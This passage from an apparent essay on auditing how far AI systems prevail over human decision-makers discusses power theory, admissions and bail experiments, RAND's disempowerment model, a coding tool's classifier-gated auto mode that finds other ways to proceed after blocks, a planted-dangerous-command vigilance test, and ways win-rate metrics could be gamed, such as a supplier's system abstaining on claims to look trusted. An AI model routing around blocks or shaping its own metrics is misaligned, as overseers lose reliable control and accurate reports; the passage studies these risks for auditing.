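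The schedule for each person needs more planning and staff than a lottery for each claim. In an office with eight caseworkers, differences between individuals could easily hide the effect. A lottery for each claim in the first weeks would be a reasonable compromise, provided the auditors describe its result as short-term influence.

### Changing the recommendation

An experiment on university admissions comes closer to Nagel's definition. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective US university that used a model to score applicants from 1 to 10 in its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score the officers saw, because deliberately showing officers an unfavourable score would have been unethical. The models gave different scores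 to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants.

Showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Yet applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted. The models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so their scores would correlate with admission even if the officers ignored them, much as the votes of Dahl's chameleon senator correlate with the Senate's decisions. An auditor who looked only at agreement would have credited the scores with influence they may not have had.

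Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants for whom the officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

The result may mean that officers gave the score little weight, or that they relied on it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The average gap between the models was about 1.5 points. The officers also saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject.

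### Measures of changed minds

A difference in match rates can conceal changes in opposite directions. If a recommendation persuades five caseworkers and irritates five others into doing the opposite, the match rate stays the same although ten decisions changed. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a switching rate, the probability that assistance changes a decision from what the person would have chosen alone. For a choice between two options, one of them correct, it equals

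P(correct alone) + P(correct with AI) − 2 × P(correct both times)

If a caseworker is right on 80% of claims alone, 85% with the system, and 75% both with and without it, the system corrects 10% of her decisions (85 − 75) and spoils 5% (80 − 75), so it changes 15% in total. Calculating this rate requires decisions made with and without the system on the same claims, so the Dane County trial cannot provide it. The trial shows only that the tool changed at least about 5.6% of decisions, allowing for sampling error.

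Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, define influence more broadly, as a system's capacity to change a person's mind, perception or confidence. They argue that neither agreement nor the switching rate is enough to measure it. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, people and AI systems agreed up to 81% of the time, but the highest score on the influence index was 0.27, for X-rays. The two numbers are on different scales, but they support the point that high agreement can coexist with modest influence. Campagner and colleagues also connect influence with better decisions, because they want to help designers fit systems to users. An audit of who prevails should treat influence and decision quality separately, since a system can be very influential and still be wrong.

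The audit form should include a separate question about the caseworker's confidence. A recommendation that confirms a caseworker's view changes neither her decision nor the match rate, but it may make her less willing to reconsider when the claimant complains.

### Who is able to decide

Influence on past cases does not show who could decide the next one. *The Concept of Power* and the experiments look at what people did. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, look instead at which groups can settle an outcome. Their model, published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any single member would end that ability. The model tracks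 how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose the city has an appeals panel of three people who decide by majority. Any two of them can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, each made up of two people. If the city replaces one person with an AI system that has a vote, two of the three minimal coalitions include the AI system. If the city then makes the AI system's decision final, the only minimal coalition is the AI system alone.

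Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A panel of people who must decide everything unanimously also fits this description, because only the whole panel can settle anything. Whether having only one such coalition is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to it.

In the invented office, the rules let each caseworker decide a claim alone, so a count of coalitions based on those rules would give the AI system no power, even though its preference prevails in 73% of contested decisions. The experiments have the opposite limitation, because they might find little influence in an office that had just given the system final authority over a type of claim that has not come up yet. An audit should report both the count and the experimental results. The model also covers AI systems that control which options reach people,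 a form of influence that neither the win rate nor a count of votes will reveal.

In a June 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux said the team was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. He suggested tracking how often people override recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. Data on these trends is easier to collect than a list of decisive coalitions, but a fall in overrides is ambiguous unless the contest rate is also known.

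### The case for sensible delegation

People may follow an AI system because it is good at the job. A manager who hands routine calculations to software and accepts nearly all the results has not lost control of her office, and an audit that counted every accepted result as a defeat would mislead her. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises this objection to measures of AI adoption, arguing that people are not necessarily disempowered if they all use AI to write their code. The objection applies equally to the AI win rate and to influence. Answering it requires evidence about whether the system is accurate, whether people consented to the arrangement, and whether they can still reverse it.

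Ben-Michael and colleagues use the lottery to compare accuracy, since they don't know how people held on cash bail would have behaved after a signature bond. The lottery makes the arrested people in the two groups similar, so about the same share of each group should behave well if given a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, the judge must be imposing cash bail on correspondingly more of them.

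For example, in Imai and colleagues' data on missed court dates, the judge without the tool gave signature bonds to 218 people who missed a date and 487 who did not, out of 943 cases. With the tool, the judge gave them to 221 and 484, out of 948. Mistaken releases rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Correct releases fell by about 0.6 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have risen by the same amount. The total error rate was about 0.8 points higher with the tool, a difference well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

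They also estimated that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended. If it had prevailed more often in Dane County, the court would probably have made worse decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, however, about 90% of judges did worse than the tool. The same AI win rate could therefore be too high in one court and too low in another.

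Some decisions have no correct answer. Lee and colleagues point out that admissions officers weigh several aims that no single scale can combine. Even in bail cases, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a community considers new crimes serious enough. A system can predict perfectly and still make a trade-off that the principal would reject.

Consent depends on what people knew when they delegated. The manager of the invented office may have agreed to let the system handle simple renewals, then check incomes, then draft refusals. Boudreaux warns that each such step might make perfect sense, yet thousands of them could leave no human really deciding anything. Approval of every step is therefore weak evidence that anyone approved the combined result. Auditors could show the manager the system's influence across the whole office and ask whether she intended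 it. Her answer would not show that claimants consented, because they never had a say in the delegation.

Reversal requires both authority and ability. The manager may have the right to switch the system off but no staff who can still calculate a claim without it. RAND also lists the cost of removing systems that have become part of many procedures, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. One way to test this is to measure the skilling effect. The office could withdraw the system from some experienced users for a month and compare the accuracy and speed of their decisions with those of caseworkers who had never used it. If the experienced users did worse, the tool may have eroded their skills.

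The office can run this test only if it has staff who have never used the system, so it has to set that group aside before introducing the system more widely. Without such a group, it could compare staff with their own earlier records, but changes in the claims or the rules might explain part of the difference.

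## Disagreements that leave no record, and choices that never arise

Auditors can code a dispute when a record shows that a person wanted one outcome and an AI system recommended another. Many conflicts leave no such record. A caseworker in the invented housing-benefit office may disagree with a recommendation and say nothing. She may guess what the system or her manager will accept and propose only that. Or she may never see the option she would have preferred, and so have nothing to disagree with. Auditors need different evidence for each of these situations.

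### Silence and anticipation

Powerful people keep quiet too. Wolfinger recalls a 1950s study of Seattle in which Delbert Miller identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue decided during the research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions from making membership a condition of employment. Most of the leading businessmen favoured the law but were afraid to say so publicly, and it failed. Anyone relying on their public statements would have missed that they had lost.

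Silence is also hard to interpret because people comply for different reasons. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine a man in uniform who halts at an armed sentry's order. If he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have halted without the gun, much as the drivers in Dahl's example would have kept right anyway. Bachrach and Baratz call it power only if he halts because he fears the gun, since they define power as a conflict in which one side complies for fear of a sanction. An AI system usually can't impose sanctions itself, so a caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation out of fear is probably afraid of the people who review her overrides. Auditors should look at how those people treat her.

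In 1937, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. In an example from Bachrach and Baratz, a president sends Congress only the bills that most of its members are likely to accept. Congress passes all of them, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress.

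An AI system can build up a perfect record in the same way. If the supplier retrains the system on caseworkers' overrides, it may stop recommending the kinds of refusal they used to reject, and the disputes would disappear because the caseworkers had got their way. Caseworkers can also adjust to the system. If it always recommends refusing hardship claims that lack a landlord's letter, a caseworker may stop putting such claims forward. The logs would look the same in both cases, with few disputes.

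Critics of Dahl's New Haven study raised this problem. The Citizens Action Commission, which included prominent businessmen, did not object to Mayor Lee's redevelopment proposals, and Dahl took this as part of his evidence that business did not dominate the programme. The critics suspected that Lee had proposed only what the commission would accept. Wolfinger answers that Dahl had much other evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under the mayor's control. That reputation supports Dahl's account, but the lack of objections fits either account.

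People can also change their behavior because they expect a reaction that would never have come, which Bachrach and Baratz call the "rule of misanticipated reactions". For example, caseworkers may follow recommendations because they think managers count overrides against them, even though no manager has ever looked at the overrides.

Auditors could test for anticipation by changing the reaction people expect. For a month, the office could choose half the claims by lottery and tell caseworkers that they won't have to justify overrides on those claims. If caseworkers override the system more often on those claims than on the rest, they had been holding back. To find out whether the system has adjusted to the caseworkers, auditors could run the same files through the versions from before and after retraining. Neither test would reveal an option that nobody in the office has thought of.

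### Options that never reach a decision

Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who study only decisions overlook "nondecision-making", which they defined as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Nondecision-making keeps a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide, so it differs from deciding not to act.

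Bachrach and Baratz use the example of Springdale, a small town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town decided everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. As a result, no one had to vote against them. Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. They replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance, along with the values and procedures that keep it from being raised.

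Wolfinger wrote in 1971 that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought the necessary data were difficult or impossible to gather, and that the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also complained that a later definition of the term was so broad that decision-makers would commit a nondecision every time they won. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision because it helped to sustain a split between middle-class and militant Black residents. In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Wolfinger adds that his critic Frey agreed that their research procedures were unsatisfactory.

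Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of nondecisions requires nothing beyond ordinary analysis of decisions, and that it fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam contradicted himself by claiming that decision analysis could observe such acts while also calling them nonevents that nobody could observe. Their point about his logic is fair, but it does not give researchers a method.

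Debnam's claim is more convincing for an office that uses AI than for Springdale, because software can save much of what people never saw. If a system drafts lists of options, auditors can compare them with everything the rules allow and may find, for example, that they never include a temporary hardship payment. They can then treat the design of the lists as a decision, with the manager as principal, and ask whether she wanted the payment left out.

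Ranking can hide cases without anybody rejecting them. Suppose the system ranks 1,000 claimants by their need for urgent help, and staff have time to read only the first 100 files. Auditors draw 90 of the other 900 at random, and staff say they would have offered urgent help in nine. The auditors therefore estimate that staff would have offered urgent help to 90 of the 900, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 140. Nobody refused these people, so a count of disputes would miss them.

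Summaries are harder to check because each one omits most of the file, usually for good reason. A summary that leaves out a landlord's threat of eviction could stop a caseworker from considering an urgent payment. The office could pick some claims at random and give caseworkers the whole file without a summary. If caseworkers propose urgent payments more often on those claims, the summaries are probably omitting something that matters.

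Anthropic's coding tool shows how automatic checks can remove choices from a user's view. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. When the mode's classifier blocks an action, the tool usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. A user may therefore never see a command she would have rejected, or a blocked command she would have approved. An auditor who counted the prompts she rejected before and after the change would find fewer disputes, whether her control over the work had increased or decreased.

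Wolfinger's complaint about broad definitions suggests a strict rule for counting missing options. An option counts only if the office's rules allowed it, an identifiable person says she would have chosen it, and evidence shows that the system's list, ranking or summary kept it from her. Auditors can then apply Debnam's distinction by checking whether somebody told the system to leave the option out or the system merely reproduced past practice.

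### Looking for hidden disputes

Recording a caseworker's judgement before she sees the system's recommendation reveals when she disagrees and then silently gives way. But writing a view down may make her stick to it. She may also adjust what she writes, putting "refuse" because she expects the system to recommend refusal and expects to be questioned if she differs from it. Keeping the forms from her managers should help. The auditors can also give some of the same files to caseworkers in an office without the system and compare the answers.

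An office can run a system silently, saving its recommendations but showing them to nobody. This is best done before launch, when staff cannot yet have adjusted to the system. Auditors can then see how often staff decide differently from the system and which kinds of claim they put forward. This baseline becomes less useful with time. Wang and Baiocchi, in their framework for measuring the effects of repeated exposure, assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and that what one person sees does not affect a colleague's decisions. The first assumption fails if the supplier updates the model, and the second fails if caseworkers tell one another what the system tends to refuse, even if some of them never see a recommendation.

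When nobody has recorded prior judgements, auditors can take a random sample of apparent agreements and give each file to a second caseworker, without the recommendation or the outcome. In the invented office, the log shows 9,705 accepted recommendations in a year, including 805 where a caseworker disagreed and lost but the log does not show it. A sample of 300 would contain about 25 of these hidden disputes. But the second caseworker may also agree with the system. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, a second person chose the system's answer in about 64% of disagreements. At that rate, the auditors would find only nine of the 25. If the two caseworkers also differed on 5% of the other 275 files, the auditors would find 23 differences in total, 14 of them unrelated to a hidden dispute. Saved drafts could help auditors to tell which differences came from hidden disputes,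 for instance if the first caseworker had begun a letter granting the claim and then deleted it.

The auditors should also ask people who lost, and people outside the process, which issues are missing. Claimants, welfare advisers and former caseworkers may know of requests that the office never considers. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* recommends widening participation and better informing participants as ways to challenge the exclusion of issues. But Bachrach and Baratz doubted that direct questions would reveal much. According to Wolfinger, they thought that some people would be unaware of a nondecision, and that others would want to conceal it or be preoccupied with their defeat. A claimant cannot easily complain about a payment she has never heard of, so the auditors could show her the full list of payments that the rules allow and ask which she would have requested.

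Comparing similar offices can uncover an issue that nobody mentions. Suppose the invented office and a neighbouring one without an AI system both made hardship payments on 6% of claims. A year after the invented office introduces its system, its rate has fallen to 1%, while its neighbour's is still 6%. This suggests that the system caused the fall, although a new manager or a tighter budget could also explain it.

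Matthew Crenson compared two cities to study why some places made no political issue of air pollution. Baldwin's discussion of that work shows why the absence of an issue does not prove suppression. The political theorist Steven Lukes treated steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, as dominated. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed the air could be made cleaner without any loss of jobs. If jobs would have been lost, the workers might have kept quiet because they preferred to keep theirs. Auditors who find fewer hardship payments should likewise ask what staff and claimants would have had to give up for more payments to be made.

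### Anthropic's test with planted commands

A seeded case is a test case with a known fault, placed among real ones to see whether people object. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using seeded cases to find out whether people are rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions.

Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the coding tool in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier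 blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The setting raises bigger doubts. Anthropic studied its own product and used the result to support making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each planted command appeared.

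The 5% figure is still striking because it is close to the rate at which users reject permission prompts in ordinary work, about 3%. Someone who rejected prompts at random at that rate would catch about 3% of the planted commands without reading any of them. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different.

The test measured vigilance rather than disagreement. A tester who approved a destructive command probably did not want its effects, but she may not have read it, in which case she had formed no judgement for the AI to override. We can therefore infer little about an AI win rate from the result, but it does show that an approval late in a long session is weak evidence that the person agreed.

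A benefit office could measure both by combining seeded cases with prior judgements. Auditors would take a claim that clearly qualifies and change the system's recommendation from grant to refuse. If the caseworker writes "grant" before seeing the recommendation and then accepts the refusal, she has given way to a recommendation the auditors know is wrong. The office would have to stop the refusal before it reached the claimant.

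Seeded cases also reveal only the faults auditors think to plant, as a commenter on the forum post points out. The commenter adds that the method ignores institutional incentives. For example, staff may notice a fault but not respond for fear of liability, or the institution may respond too slowly. Auditors should therefore follow a seeded objection through the office to see whether anyone acts on it.

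### Estimating the disputes missing from two lists

Auditors studying last year's disputes cannot go back and record prior judgements, but they may be able to estimate how many disputes they have missed. One method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch more. If 40% of the new catch have marks, they infer that they marked about 40% of all the fish.

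Suppose that another invented office has 60 disputes in its log, that interviews turn up 50, and that 20 appear in both lists. The log contains 20 of the 50 disputes from the interviews, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all disputes, then

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists contain 90 different disputes (60 + 50 − 20), so the estimate implies that another 60 appear in neither. A standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 185 for the total.

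The calculation assumes that a dispute in the log is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. That is probably false, because a loud argument tends to leave a written record and people also remember it. The overlap between the two lists is then too large, and the estimate is too low. With the following numbers, twice as many disputes would produce nearly the same two lists.

| Another invented office | Loud disputes | Quiet disputes | Total |
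|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| In the log | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found in interviews | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| In both lists | 20 | 0 or 1 | 20 or 21 |

The log contains half the loud disputes and the interviews turn up 40%, but each list contains only 5% of the quiet ones. The true total of 300 lies far outside the interval because the interval accounts only for chance. The method gives the right answer for the loud disputes alone (50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100), but it fails for the quiet ones, where one match more or less greatly changes the estimate.

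Capture-recapture can be tested on Anthropic's study, which planted 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 143 and the classifier caught 937. Both caught 137, since the classifier missed only six of the commands that the testers caught. Using the two sets of catches as lists, capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978. That is closer to the true total than the 943 commands that at least one side caught, but it is 7% too low because the commands that testers noticed were also easier for the classifier to detect. The error could be much larger for office disputes.

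Mistakes can also push the estimate up. If the auditors fail to recognize five of the 20 matches because a caseworker remembers the wrong month, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. The estimate also rises if interviewers ask specifically for disputes that are not in the log. Auditors who have avoided these errors can present 150 as a probable minimum, but they should not use it as the denominator of an AI win rate, because the missing disputes are the quiet ones, which people are more likely to have lost.

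### When people come to think as the system does

Disputes may also disappear because people's judgements change. Suppose the auditors return to the invented housing-benefit office in each of the next two years and find the following.

| Invented housing-benefit office | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Contested decisions | 1,100 | 700 | 400 |
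| AI preference adopted in contested decisions | 805 | 455 | 220 |
| Contest rate | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| AI win rate | 73% | 65% | 55% |

People now disagree with the system much less often, and the number of contested decisions in which they prevented the AI preference from being adopted has fallen from 295 to 180. The AI win rate has also fallen, so anyone looking at it alone would conclude that people are regaining control. An audit therefore has to report the AI win rate, the contest rate and the share of decisions on which caseworkers are undecided together in every period.

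Caseworkers may contest a smaller share of the system's recommendations over time for several reasons. The system may have improved or adjusted to the caseworkers, the claims may have become simpler, or the caseworkers' judgements may have moved towards the system's recommendations. To separate these causes, the auditors could keep 200 files from the first year, with the recommendations the system made then. Each year, they would ask caseworkers who had not handled those files to judge them under the first year's rules, without seeing the recommendations. If the caseworkers match the saved recommendations on 178 files in the first year and 190 in the third, the change must come from their judgements, apart from chance, because the files, rules and recommendations are the same. The auditors can also run the current system on the old files to see whether its recommendations have moved towards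 the caseworkers' original answers.

Staff turnover complicates this test. A caseworker who learned the job with the system may agree with it from her first day, so the auditors have no earlier view of hers to compare. They should report new and experienced staff separately and, if possible, give the same files to new staff in an office without the system. Staff don't always come to agree with a system over time. Wang and Baiocchi also consider "alert fatigue", in which people increasingly ignore a tool, and cite evidence that a tool's early mistakes can make people sceptical of it later.

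In 1974, Lukes added this kind of influence to the debate as a "third face" of power, in which people raise no grievance because others have shaped what they want. In their reply to Debnam, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that their own idea of interests was probably too narrow to analyse a consensus with no open or hidden dissent.

But shaping people's views does not always harm them. Baldwin recounts that Lukes first defined power as always harmful to the people subject to it, then in 2005 called this a mistake, citing teaching and parenting among the counterexamples. Caseworkers may likewise have learned from a good system. The auditors can check this on archived files where the law gives a clear answer. If caseworkers now get more of those right, some of the convergence is learning. Where the rules allow discretion, the auditors can report how far judgements have moved without claiming to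 know what the caseworkers ought to think.

### Staging and suppressing disputes

No institution is known to publish an AI win rate, so there is no record of anyone manipulating one, but it would not be difficult. If a regulator wanted to see people in charge, a manager could instruct the system to make 500 obviously bad recommendations on trivial matters and let caseworkers reject them all. In the first-year figures for the invented office, the AI would then have won 805 of 1,600 disputes, and its win rate would fall from 73% to 50%. The contest rate would also rise from 11% to 16%, which should make the auditors suspicious. They could save the system's instructions at random times through the year and look for changes just before an audit. They could also give the disputed files to an earlier version of the system, which would probably not make the same bad recommendations. Weighting disputes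 by their stakes would make staged disputes about trivial matters less effective.

An office could also suppress disputes. If caseworkers learned to write "undecided" on 400 claims that they would have contested and lost, the AI win rate would fall to 58% (405 out of 700) and the contest rate to 7%. The contest rate might fall just as far if people had come to agree with the system, but in this case there would be 400 more undecided answers. A manager might instead encourage caseworkers to guess the system's recommendation and write that down. This would be harder to detect, although caseworkers from another office might give different answers on the same files.

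The easiest way for the office to improve its score is to give the system more authority. Suppose it lets the system decide all 9,500 routine claims by itself, and the auditors exclude those claims because no caseworker sees a recommendation. Only the 500 major decisions remain, and the AI win rate drops from 73% to 30%. To prevent this, the auditors have to keep automated decisions in the sampling frame, publish how many there are, and have caseworkers judge a sample of them blind, as they do with other delegated cases.

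A supplier might present a high AI win rate as a sign of trust in its product. It could raise that rate by having the system make no recommendation on claims where caseworkers usually reject its advice. Auditors would need to count the claims on which the system abstained and, where they can, obtain the recommendations it would have made.

Tying rewards to these figures makes all of these problems more likely. A caseworker has a reason to invent disagreements if her appraisal depends on how often she disagrees with the system, and a reason to hide them if it depends on how quickly she clears claims. In either case, her prior judgement may reflect what she thinks her manager wants to read.
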